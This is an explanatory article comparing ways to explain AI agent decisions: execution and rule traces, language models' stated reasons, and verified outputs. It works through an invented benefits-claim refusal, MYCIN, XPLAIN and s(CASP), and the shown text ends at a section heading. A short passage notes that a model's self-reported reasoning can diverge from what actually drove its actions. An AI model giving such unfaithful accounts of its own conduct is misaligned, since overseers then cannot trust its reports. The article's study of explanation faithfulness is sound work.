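# Explaining what an AI agent did and why: rule traces, language models' stated reasons and verified outputs compared

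## What has to be explained when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out over several steps, often by calling other software. For example, a program that opens a claimant's file, works out a monthly income, decides the claim and sends the letter is an agent, but a program that only sorts job advertisements into two piles is not.

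Most agents now run on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers usually build agents by giving the model tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The tools and the code that connects them to the model are together called scaffolding. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the system works towards it with little further help.

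Definitions of an agent differ between fields. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set working criteria for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used products, instead of choosing one of these definitions. A system had to operate with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. A claims agent built for one job would not meet the last criterion because it can't handle a range of tasks, though it is an agent in the plain sense above. Staufer and colleagues also warn that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention.

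### A refused claim

The following case and its numbers are invented. A household of three applies for food assistance. The monthly income limit for a household of that size is 2,900 dollars. The pay slip in the file shows 1,200 dollars every two weeks. A year has 26 pay periods, so the monthly income is 1,200 × 26 / 12 = 2,600 dollars, and the claim should succeed.

The agent reads the slip as weekly. It computes 1,200 × 52 / 12 = 5,200 dollars, finds that this is above the limit and refuses the claim. The file also contains a caseworker's note urging refusal.

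### Explaining a prediction and explaining a run

Many of the standard methods for explaining machine learning grew up around single predictions. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write that older setting as $y = f(x)$: one input, one fixed function, one output. The thing to explain is which parts of $x$ pushed $y$ one way or the other, and two popular techniques, SHAP and LIME, do so by giving each input feature a score. An agent leaves a trajectory instead:

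$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, o_0, s_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, s_T)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's internal state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $o_t$ is the observation it receives in return. Success and failure are properties of the whole sequence.

The difference matters in practice for the refused claim. Scoring the inputs to the agent's final decision would probably rank the figure of 5,200 dollars highest. That ranking would be accurate but of little use to the household, because the mistake happened earlier, when the agent treated a wage paid every two weeks as a weekly wage.

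Finding that step requires an execution trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and actions. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) sorts a trace's entries into user queries, tool inputs, tool outputs, reflections, errors and the final response. It separates tool inputs from tool outputs so that a reader can tell what the agent supplied from what its environment returned. In the refused claim, "every two weeks" came from the file and "weekly" came from the agent, so a log that mixed the two sources would hide the error.

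Chaduvula and colleagues ran experiments to compare explanations of single predictions with explanations of agent runs. For single predictions, they classified job advertisements and checked whether the ranking of important words survived small changes to the input. The ranking was mostly stable for a simple statistical classifier (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order) and less stable for a small neural network (0.61). For agents, they had a language model read the execution traces of 50 airline customer-service tasks and mark six kinds of fault. One fault, losing track of the current state, appeared about 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones (53 per cent against 19 per cent). Those percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper's performance figures give 22 and 28. The pattern did not recur on a second set of 33 web tasks, but the agent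 completed only two of those, too few to conclude anything.

They then ran a SHAP analysis on the fault marks. It ranked the faults by how strongly they tended to go with failure overall, but it could not locate where a particular run went wrong. This second result is weaker than it looks, because six yes-or-no marks per run contain no information about steps, and no method could have recovered the step from them. The case for traces rests on the simpler point that explaining a sequence of steps requires a record of those steps.

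### Four questions about one refusal

Someone who asks for an explanation of the refusal may want any of four things, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A complete execution trace establishes what the agent did. The agent opened the file, read the slip, computed a monthly income of 5,200 dollars, compared it with the limit and refused.

The most obvious possible cause of the refusal is the misread pay period, since 5,200 dollars is enough for a refusal by itself. But the caseworker's note may also have contributed. The agent might have refused at 2,600 dollars because of the note, or the note might have influenced how it read the slip. A log that contains both documents isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Someone has to find out what the agent would have done without the note.

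Whether the refusal was permitted depends on a rule and a set of facts. The rule requires refusal given the figure in the agent's record but forbids it given the true figure.

The decision was plainly wrong, since the household qualifies. But asking whether a decision is right involves more than checking the arithmetic. A person could do the sum and apply the limit correctly, and still think 2,900 dollars is too low for three people.

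In the literature on agents and norms, Langley's *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019) draws similar distinctions between an agent that can give its reasons on request, one that follows the norms of its society, and one that explains its conduct in terms of those norms. His example is a driver who rushes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, speeding, running red lights and at one point driving on the pavement. The driver broke the law, but most people would still defend him. Langley treats this as a conflict between norms, in which the norm of saving a life outranks the traffic code. Someone who uses "permitted" to mean only what the written law allows would say instead that the drive was forbidden but right.

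A cause can also fail to be a justification. *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (2013) gives the example of a man who steals after losing his job. Losing the job explains the theft but does not excuse it. Similarly, if the caseworker's note influenced the agent, it belongs in a true account of the cause, but it does not justify the household losing its claim. Some systems try to show that an action was permitted. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) presents an agent that defends its choices in ordinary sentences by appealing to explicit rules written in temporal logic, a notation for what must or must not happen over time.

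### Three kinds of explanation

A rule trace records which explicit rules fired, on which facts, to reach a conclusion. Only an agent that decides by explicit rules can produce one. For the refused claim, the trace would list only the monthly income of 5,200 dollars, the limit of 2,900 dollars, and the rule that fired, "refuse if income exceeds the limit". Langley notes that early explanation systems already recorded their chains of inference and recounted them when a user asked for a justification.

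Stated reasons are the reasons a language model gives in words for its own answer or action, whether before or after it. Chain of thought is the text a model writes as reasoning before it answers or acts. A model that has refused the claim might write that the household's income exceeds the limit, and might or might not mention the note. Chaduvula and colleagues describe such text as self-reported and point out that it can differ from what drove the behaviour, especially when tool results or memory updates were the main influence.

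A verified output is an answer or action that a formal checker has confirmed meets a written specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "specification" broadly, for any specific definition of how a system should behave, but a formal checker needs that definition in logic or code. The output often comes with a certificate, which is data that lets a simple checker confirm that the output meets the specification. For the claim, the certificate could be the income figure, the limit and the clause that compares them, and the household's lawyer could rerun the comparison on a laptop. This kind of explanation shows only that the answer meets the specification, not how the agent arrived at it.

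A post-hoc explanation comes after the decision, from a process other than the one that made the decision. SHAP scores are post-hoc, and so is a letter that a second language model drafts from the file once the claim is closed. Langley would not accept a plausible post-hoc rationalisation from an agent. He wants genuine insight into why it acted, and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets are inadequate. Vineis and colleagues call agents built on language models the dominant kind, so this standard would exclude most agents now in use. Their own method for explaining these agents is post-hoc.

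### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the decision. It is plausible if people find it convincing, even if it is unfaithful. Suppose the caseworker's note caused the refusal, and the agent would have refused at any income. A letter that reads "your monthly income of 5,200 dollars exceeds the limit of 2,900 dollars" would be plausible but unfaithful, while one that reads "a caseworker's note recommended refusal" would be faithful, though few people would find it a convincing reason to deny anyone food. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. If the misread slip caused the refusal, a faithful explanation accurately reports that mistake, which is what the household most needs to know.

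Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use an invented example to show how easily a useful explanation can be mistaken for a faithful one. A system highlights words in its input as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and their own performance improves, even though the highlights give no information about how the system reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it, such as when a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

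They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A supervisor who finds the refusal letter sensible has judged only its plausibility. Because any explanation simplifies, they ask for faithfulness to be graded by degree, for each task and type of input, rather than treated as all or nothing. Six years later, faithfulness is still hard to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can test it only through proxies, and the results vary across tasks and models.

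"Faithful" has other uses that can cause confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some authors call a text faithful when it stays true to the user's input, as a good summary does. Vineis and colleagues use the word to mean that an explanation matches the execution trace. They had people rate this, which is reasonable because a person can read a log. An explanation can get a perfect score on that scale without showing what caused the refusal.

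### What a guarantee depends on

Every guarantee that comes with an explanation is conditional. With a rule trace, the conclusion is what the rules require if the recorded rules are the ones that ran and the recorded facts are true. A verified output is lawful if the specification matches the law, the facts supplied to the checker are true and the checker is sound. A model's stated reasons support a conclusion about what caused its action only if they reflect the actual cause, and establishing that requires evidence other than the reasons themselves. Vineis and colleagues state that they assume the log holds enough to reconstruct what the agent did, and that they do not assess whether its final answer is correct.

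The refusal meets many of these conditions and is still wrong. The rule fired as written, a checker would accept that 5,200 is greater than 2,900, and the sentence in the letter follows from the figures. But the income figure is incorrect, and all three kinds of explanation will repeat the error unless somebody compares the figure with the pay slip.

### The common view

Many people think the choice of architecture largely determines how well anyone can explain an agent. Abou Ali and Dornaika (2025) present this view in a table in *Agentic AI*, a survey of 90 studies. They divide agents into symbolic ones, which work by explicit logic and planning, and neural ones, which generate their next step statistically. Systems that combine a learned network with explicit rules, logic or a solver are called neuro-symbolic, or hybrid. The table below condenses the survey's comparison.

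| | Symbolic agent | Neural agent | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "Inherently high" | "Inherently low" | No separate rating |
| Ground for the rating | The reasoning is a series of logical steps or rule firings | The reasoning emerges from activity inside the network | – |
| Proposed source of explanations | The agent's own trace | Post-hoc methods and compulsory decision logs | Symbolic modules that explain neural decisions |
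| Difficulty that remains | Why a given rule exists can stay opaque | Post-hoc explanations are often unreliable | Governance problems of both parents |

On this view, the sensible course is to combine the two, using the network to handle messy documents and the rules to provide reliability and reasons. Abou Ali and Dornaika expect the most progress from this combination.

Their ratings are based on how each architecture works, not on measurements of actual explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg had already objected to this kind of argument, saying that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. They cite attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight some words of the input above others. Researchers had treated those weights as built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

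The refused claim gives another reason for caution. A hybrid agent could use a language model to read the pay slip and a rule to apply the limit. Every step of its rule trace would be readable, but the trace would start from the 5,200 dollars the model had read. The next sections test the common view on each kind of explanation, starting with the rule trace, where the case for that view is strongest.

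## How does a rule trace explain a decision?

A rule trace comes from a rule engine, a program that draws conclusions by applying if-then rules to a store of facts. The rules are separate from the code that applies them, so a lawyer can read a rule without reading the program, and an agency can change an income limit without rewriting anything else. Three rules are enough for the refused claim:

- R1: if a household earns A dollars per pay period and has N pay periods a year, its monthly income is A × N / 12.
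- R2: if the household has three members, its income limit is 2,900 dollars.
- R3: if the monthly income exceeds the limit, refuse the claim.

The agent's language model only reads the documents and enters what it finds as facts. R1 does the conversion, so the trace starts from the pay slip rather than the 5,200 dollars. The engine grants any claim that no rule refuses.

### How the engine reaches a conclusion

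An engine can work forwards from the facts, which is called forward chaining. It compares the conditions of every rule with the store, fires a rule whose conditions hold, adds that rule's conclusion to the store and starts again. It stops when no rule can add anything new. For the refused claim, the store begins with pay of 1,200 dollars, a weekly pay period and a household of three. R1 and R2 can fire immediately, but R3 can fire only after they have added an income and a limit to the store.

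Backward chaining starts from a question instead. To find out whether to refuse, the engine looks for a rule that concludes "refuse" and finds R3. It then treats R3's conditions as new questions (what is the income, what is the limit?) and continues until it reaches facts in the file. If a fact is missing, the engine can prompt a person for it. This suits a consultation, because the person enters only the facts the engine needs.

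Sometimes several rules could fire at once. R1 and R2 can fire in either order with the same result, but other rules conflict. Suppose the agency adds a rule that gives a household with a disabled member a limit of 5,500 dollars. A household of three with a disabled member now matches two limit rules. If its recorded income is 5,200 dollars, one rule leads to a refusal and the other to a grant. Engines settle such conflicts by a fixed strategy. They may apply the rule with more conditions, since it is probably an exception to the general one, or follow priorities that the rules' author assigned.

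### From a list of firings to a proof tree

Each time a rule fires, the engine can write down which rule it was, which facts it used and what it added. For the refused claim the record would look like this:

```
FACTS AT THE START
F1  pay per period = 1,200     source: pay slip
F2  pay period = weekly        source: agent's reading of the pay slip
F3  household size = 3         source: application form

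FIRINGS
1   R1 used F1, F2   added F4: monthly income = 1,200 × 52 / 12 = 5,200
2   R2 used F3       added F5: income limit = 2,900
3   R3 used F4, F5   added F6: refuse the claim (5,200 > 2,900)
```

A program can turn this list into a proof tree mechanically. It starts from the conclusion, finds the firing that added it, and places the facts used by that firing underneath. It then does the same for each of those facts until every branch ends in a fact that no rule produced.

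```
refuse the claim                   R3: 5,200 > 2,900
├── monthly income = 5,200         R1: 1,200 × 52 / 12
│   ├── pay per period = 1,200     pay slip
│   └── pay period = weekly        agent's reading of the pay slip
└── income limit = 2,900           R2
    └── household size = 3         application form
```

The tree leaves out any rule firing that played no part in the refusal, such as a rule that checked the household's address. It also omits the order of steps that did not depend on each other. The resulting tree is short enough to check against the file, and the wrong fact is easy to see on the fourth line.

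The caseworker's note does not appear in the tree. None of the three rules uses it as a condition, so it cannot have influenced any step from the starting facts to the refusal. It could still have influenced how the language model read the pay slip before the engine started.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

The technique goes back to MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. MYCIN used backward chaining and asked the doctor questions as it went. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe the record it kept, called a history tree. Each node held a goal, such as identifying an organism, and the rules MYCIN had tried for that goal. If a rule had failed, the node recorded why. When a rule needed a value MYCIN did not have, finding that value became a new goal one level down.

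Two commands let the doctor move around the tree. In one printed consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints the rule it is working on. It separates the conditions it has already established (the organism's staining, rod shape and use of oxygen) from the one still open. A second WHY moves one level up the tree and shows that another rule uses the category to find the organism's identity.

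The HOW command moves down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the organism's use of oxygen, the program gives the rule and the strength of its evidence, 0.8 on a scale where 1 is certainty. When the doctor asks about the staining, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question. That reply marks the bottom of the tree, where the program relies on input rather than inference. In the refused claim, using HOW on the 5,200 dollars would lead to R1, and using it on "weekly" would lead to the agent's reading of the slip.

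MYCIN's developers built all its rules from about 60 basic functions and gave each function a sentence template, so the English text on the screen was a translation of the rule that the engine had run. But programmers had written their knowledge of how the engine worked into the explanation routines by hand, and the routines did not read the engine's code. A later change to the engine could therefore have left MYCIN describing a procedure it no longer followed.

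### Justification trees in answer set programming

Many current rule-based systems use answer set programming, or ASP. An ASP program can have several consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. In ASP, "not" before a statement means that the program cannot derive it. This makes it easy to write rules with exceptions, which is why people use ASP for law. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) encodes articles of the Italian Criminal Code this way. Its rule for theft by snatching requires a theft with violence towards the object but not the person, because violence towards the person would make it robbery.

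Most ASP solvers replace the variables in the rules with every possible value and then run a general search for answer sets. Unlike MYCIN, which keeps a history tree, they output conclusions without the rules behind them, so Dovier and colleagues add a separate tool, xASP, that builds a graph of the supporting rules afterwards. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys 15 explanation methods and points out that most are also post-hoc, meaning that they reconstruct the reasoning. The reconstructed graph can be a valid proof of the answer, but it does not record how the solver reached it. It is still enough for someone who wants to know whether the rules support a refusal, because any valid proof shows that they do.

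The system s(CASP) is closer to MYCIN. It works backwards from a question and does not fill in the variables beforehand. According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), s(CASP) justifies an answer with the trace of the successful derivation.

Eiter and colleagues illustrate such a justification with a small program about a donkey. Its rules are that the manager sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, that a donkey is a musician unless the manager sells it, and that any donkey over ten is old. The donkey in the example is 25. When asked whether the manager sells it, s(CASP) answers yes and prints a tree in near-English. According to the tree, the animal is a donkey, it is old because of its age, and there is no evidence that it is a musician. The reason given for the last point is the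 assumption that the manager sells it.

That is circular in a sense. The program has two answer sets, one in which the manager sells the donkey and one in which it plays music, and the rules give neither priority. The tree shows that the sale is consistent with the rules, but it contains no reason to prefer the sale to the alternative, so it would not explain why an agent chose the sale.

Researchers disagree about whether s(CASP) is suitable for law. Dovier and colleagues argue that systems of this type scale badly and may return an answer even when the rules contradict each other and no answer set exists. This second problem would be serious because a proof from contradictory rules justifies nothing. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes a safeguard. The compiler detects rules that contradict themselves, such as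 "r holds if r does not hold", and adds a consistency check to every query. s(CASP) then correctly reports that the paper's example program has no answer set. The second objection is therefore too broad, though a check for one pattern doesn't prove that s(CASP) catches every contradiction.

Justification trees can also explain an agent's actions. In *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026) used s(CASP) to control a simulated drone that inspects buildings, delivers objects and sprays garden beds. At every step, s(CASP) searches for a legal action that brings the drone closer to its goal. One rule forbids spraying when a person is near the bed. Each action comes with a justification tree. Each round of reasoning takes about 1.3 seconds, which is fast enough for a delivery but perhaps too slow for dodging falling debris.

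### Explaining an action by goals and beliefs

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, another family, are easier to explain because they store information in categories that people use to explain themselves. A BDI agent keeps beliefs (its data about the world), desires (the goals it may pursue) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes the usual form of a plan in AgentSpeak, a language for such agents. A plan has a goal, some conditions on the agent's beliefs and a list of actions. For example, a claims agent might have a plan for deciding the claim that applies when the agent believes income exceeds the limit, with the actions of recording a refusal and sending the letter.

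The explanation consists of the goal and the beliefs that led the agent to select the plan. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes an early design in which the agent logs all its past beliefs, goals and actions. When a user asks about an action, an algorithm picks out the entries that explain it.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the selection precise rules. He arranges an agent's goals and plans in a tree and uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from the office of a colleague called Ann if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

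- The goal was to get kitchen coffee.
- The agent had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The algorithm finds the goal by looking above the action in the tree. It finds the beliefs by collecting the conditions that made the action possible and those that ruled out another route. It finds preferences, which Winikoff calls valuings, from routes that were open but not taken by the agent.

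The evidence for preferences is weaker than for the other parts of the explanation. Goals and beliefs are in the agent's record, but the algorithm infers a preference from the agent's choice of one open route over another. When several AgentSpeak plans apply, the interpreter selects one. If it took the first plan in the file, "it preferred its own card" would be a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. Winikoff notes that a designer can add explicit values to the tree, which would let the explanation show why one option ranked higher. But the explanation would be faithful only if the agent used those values to choose.

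For the refused claim, the BDI vocabulary is useful because a reader is more likely to check "The agent believed that the household's pay was weekly" than "monthly income: 5,200 dollars", which reads like a settled fact.

### Why did the agent not grant the claim?

People whose claim is refused usually want to know why it was not granted. A list of the rules that fired does not answer this directly, because no rule granting the claim fired. The answer has to come from the rules that could have granted it and the conditions that stopped them from firing.

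MYCIN already worked this way. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and named the clause that failed. The rule required a round organism, but this one was rod-shaped.

In s(CASP) the compiler prepares for such questions in advance. For every conclusion, Arias and colleagues have it write a dual rule that states when the conclusion does not hold. If a conclusion needs both p and q, its dual needs only one of them to fail:

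$$\neg(p \land q) \equiv \neg p \lor \neg q$$

A negative answer then has its own proof. The engine grants a claim only if R3 does not fire, which requires an income at or below the limit. The refused claim failed this condition because the recorded income is 5,200 dollars and the limit is 2,900 dollars.

The household also needs to know what would have changed the result. The income and the limit both come from other facts, so the search for the smallest change has to go down to the bottom of the tree. Any of three single changes would be enough:

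| Fact to change | Value in the record | Value that leads to a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Pay period | Weekly | Every two weeks (monthly income 2,600 dollars) |
| Pay per period | 1,200 dollars | At most 669.23 dollars a week |
| Household size | 3 | Any size with a limit of at least 5,200 dollars |

All three rows change the same number of facts. The pay period stands out only when someone checks the pay slip and finds that the recorded value is wrong. The other two rows would be true but useless to this household, which did not earn less and has no extra members.

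The smallest change also depends on what a person may alter. Eiter and colleagues describe a method for answering questions of the form "why this and not that?" It looks for an altered program that would give the other outcome, keeping as many of the original rules as possible and adding facts only from an approved list. When they add a rule that no donkey over 21 can be a musician, the method identifies that rule as the obstacle to being a musician. The user can also declare some rules fixed. A benefits agency would want to fix legal rules, such as an income limit, and vary only facts that a claimant could correct, such as a pay period.

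A "why not" answer may also be incomplete. Arias and colleagues describe a rule-based adviser that rejects laser surgery for Peter, a short-sighted student. The rules give two grounds for the rejection: Peter is short of money, and corrective lenses are the chosen treatment. The system prints only the money problem because one ground is enough to justify the rejection. This keeps explanations short, but it is risky for someone who wants to challenge a refusal. A household with two problems in its file could fix the one in the letter, apply again and be refused again. Arias and colleagues say the system could optionally list every derivation, though this would take more computing time.

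An explanation can be much shorter when the question names an alternative. If the user asks Winikoff's coffee agent why it got its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer needs only two of the full explanation's six parts: it had its own card and preferred to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical length of these contrastive answers stayed about the same once the full explanation had more than ten parts.

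Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, with 104 usable responses about a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Contrastive explanations produced about half a point more trust than full ones on a five-point scale. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. The choice of alternative seemed to matter too. One contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing it, and so didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff thinks this may be why readers preferred the full version in that case. The systems all behaved correctly, so the results do not show whether either type of explanation helps people notice a mistake.

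### What the trace guarantees

A rule trace is faithful to the engine's execution. The steps in it are the steps the engine took, and the decision followed from them. Anyone can test this by replaying the run. If F is the set of starting facts, R the set of rules and c the choices made among competing rules, then a run of the engine is a function:

$$\text{run}(F, R, c) = (T, d)$$

Here T is the trace and d is the decision. The same three inputs always produce the same trace and decision. We can also experiment by replaying the decision with a changed input. If we change F2 from "weekly" to "every two weeks" and run the engine again, it grants the claim. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for tests of systems that people call inherently interpretable, and a rule engine can pass this test while the person who doubts it watches.

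A reader can check the proof tree by hand, without the engine, to confirm that the refusal follows from the rules and the facts. This check doesn't show how the engine reached the decision, because a graph that xASP reconstructs can pass it without matching the solver's path. Showing how the engine reached the decision requires a record made during the run or a replay of the run.

One of the guarantee's four conditions is a complete log. Scott and colleagues note that when the order of events matters, the log has to preserve that order and the reason for each event. It should also include every outside input, such as today's date if a rule depends on it. Rules that failed should be logged too, because "why not" questions are harder to answer without them.

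The log also has to identify the version of each rule. Suppose the agency refuses a household with an income of 2,950 dollars in September and raises the limit to 3,000 dollars in October. A replay in November under the current rules would grant the claim, so the September decision would look like a malfunction. It also helps to record where each rule came from. Dovier and colleagues mark the rules that their system learns from past judgments, because Italian courts treat earlier judgments as suggestions and a user needs to know whether a result depends on one.

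When more than one rule could have fired, the record must include which one the agent chose and the strategy it used to choose. Otherwise, a household with a disabled member could see that the agent applied the 2,900-dollar limit but not why it didn't apply the higher one. Similarly, if no rule suggests an action for the drone, s(CASP) selects from all the legal ones, and the tree then proves that the action was allowed but doesn't show why the drone took that one rather than another.

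Finally, no step may depend on a component whose workings the engine cannot record, such as the language model that read the pay slip. If a replay calls the model again, the model may read the slip correctly, and the refusal will disappear. The replay therefore has to use the logged value, "weekly". It will reproduce everything from that point on, but it won't show why the model misread the slip.

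Kimbrell and colleagues say their drone's decisions are guaranteed to be correct and explainable. In tests of its legality rules, the drone correctly judged ten candidate actions in each of ten scenarios. But it took the identity of objects directly from the simulator, and they acknowledge that their system assumes perfect perception. A real drone would have to get its facts from a camera and a neural network. If the network missed a person standing beside a garden bed, s(CASP) would produce a valid proof that spraying was legal.

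## Where does a rule trace stop explaining?

A household could check every line of the refusal's proof tree and still ask why the income limit is 2,900 dollars. R2 supplies the figure, but the rule engine does not record who chose it or why.

### Why does the rule exist?

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found this gap when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. His main example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. MYCIN could print this rule and show that it had fired, but the system didn't contain the medical reason for it, which is that tetracycline settles in a child's developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

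MYCIN prescribed just as well without the reason, because the steps by which the drug affects teeth are the same for every child and the program didn't need to work through them each time. Doctors who followed such rules often couldn't explain them either when Clancey's team asked. Wallis and Shortliffe give a second example, a rule that pairs the antibiotic carbenicillin with another drug but doesn't state that the two work better together.

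The missing reason matters most in unusual cases. A doctor who knows about the risk to the teeth can weigh it against a dangerous infection that no other available drug would cure, but MYCIN could only check the patient's age. R1 converts pay into a monthly income by assuming it continues all year. For someone who earns 1,200 dollars a week during a six-week harvest and nothing afterwards, R1 gives 5,200 dollars a month. The trace would be accurate, but only someone who knew R1's purpose would see that R1 shouldn't apply.

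Clancey sorted the grounds for MYCIN's rules into four kinds: properties that identify a class, causes, everyday facts (a male patient is not pregnant) and definitions within medicine. He thought naming the ground was a reasonable explanation for every kind except causes. A causal explanation has no natural end, since the one for tetracycline could continue down to chemical bonding, and the right place to stop depends on what the listener already knows. An income limit is closest to a definition, so citing the legal clause would explain R2 to most people.

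The order of MYCIN's questions raised the same problem. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order its developers had entered them, so often the only reason it tried one rule before another was its rule number. Elsewhere the order was deliberate. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism, but the program had no record of how the two were connected. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger later reorganised MYCIN's knowledge and diagnostic strategy for teaching.

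### Keeping the derivation of a rule

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) proposed recording the reasons while the program is being written. He compared an ordinary expert system to a cook who can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. In XPLAIN, an automatic programmer writes the expert system and records how it arrived at each part. Swartout used it to rebuild much of a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug.

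The automatic programmer starts with two bodies of knowledge. The domain model holds facts, such as that low potassium and digitalis both make parts of the heart more likely to set their own pace, which can lead to a deadly rhythm. The domain principles hold general methods. One of them reduces the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that adds to the drug's dangerous effects. The program then works as follows:

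1. It breaks the goal "administer digitalis" into smaller goals, including "anticipate toxicity".
2. It finds the principle for that goal and searches the domain model for conditions that fit. Low potassium and high calcium both do.
3. It puts each condition into the principle and gets two specific rules, such as "if potassium is low, reduce the dose of digitalis".
4. It continues until every goal has become a basic operation, such as an addition.

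XPLAIN produces a tree that links each rule to the facts and the principle behind it. When a doctor asked the older advice program why it asked for the patient's calcium level, it could reply only that it was checking sensitivities before starting therapy. The XPLAIN version explains that it reduces the digitalis dose when calcium is high because high calcium has the same effect on the heart as digitalis.

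This answers Clancey's objection for rules that follow from recorded facts, but people still have to supply the facts and principles, and XPLAIN can't give reasons for those. Numbers are especially hard to justify. The older adviser used a reduction factor of 0.75 for high calcium. The causal explanation shows why the dose should fall, but not why it should fall by a quarter. Similarly, a benefits agency that kept the derivation of R2 could show why larger households have higher limits, but not derive the figure of 2,900 dollars.

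A recorded reason can also be wrong. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited that explanation, but the association holds and the phrase still helps students remember it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey calls a justification a design rationale, a record of what was wrong with the previous version and why its authors changed it. He no longer treats it as objective evidence that a rule is correct. Such a record would help the people who maintain a benefits rule and anyone arguing that circumstances have changed.

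### How long can a trace be before people stop following it?

Swartout's older adviser also shows that a correct trace can be hard to read. Its explanation of how it had checked a patient's thyroid function listed four actions that followed from the diagnosis. Three were record-keeping, such as adding the condition to a list. The fourth set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and a doctor had to infer from this that the patient would get a smaller dose.

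Large rule sets make the problem worse, but how much worse depends on the question. A decision tree is a set of rules arranged as successive tests, where each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives an action. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) built a tree with 100 leaves for controlling an electricity grid. Its longest path has 18 tests, so a person can check any one decision by working through at most 18. They also built a random forest, which combines the answers of 100 trees. It has 190,628 nodes, and its trees average 35.5 levels deep, so one decision could require about 3,550 tests, which nobody would check by hand.

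An agent's rule trace takes more work to follow because the agent makes many decisions in a run. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 internal nodes and a depth of 15. Following 20 decisions through such a tree would take up to 300 tests, which is tedious but possible. But a person who wants to know whether the agent could ever refuse a household that qualifies has to consider all 1,800 nodes.

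There is little direct evidence about how large a rule set people can simulate, meaning work through by hand to predict the output. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with neural networks and found few experiments with human subjects. *ReShap* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which participants used a decision tree to answer four questions while the researchers recorded their answers, trust and response times. Each question gave values for only three features, so the experiment doesn't show how people would manage with hundreds of rules.

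Size may also be a poor measure of readability. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shortens trees by cutting branches, but acknowledges that a larger tree with understandable tests may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure tests. Readability also depends on how rules interact. If an engine applies the first rule that matches, a reader confirming that rule 40 was the right one must check that the previous 39 didn't match. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) avoids this by requiring that no two rules apply to the same situation, so a reader can check each rule on its own.

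Explanations can also be shortened without changing the rules. A proof tree leaves out the rule firings that didn't contribute to the conclusion, and XPLAIN shortens its answers by tracking what it has already explained. If a doctor has just read the explanation for potassium, the one for calcium refers back to it instead of repeating the chain. Both methods still base the explanation on what the program did, but some researchers decided that this constraint was the obstacle.

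### Explanations built apart from the trace

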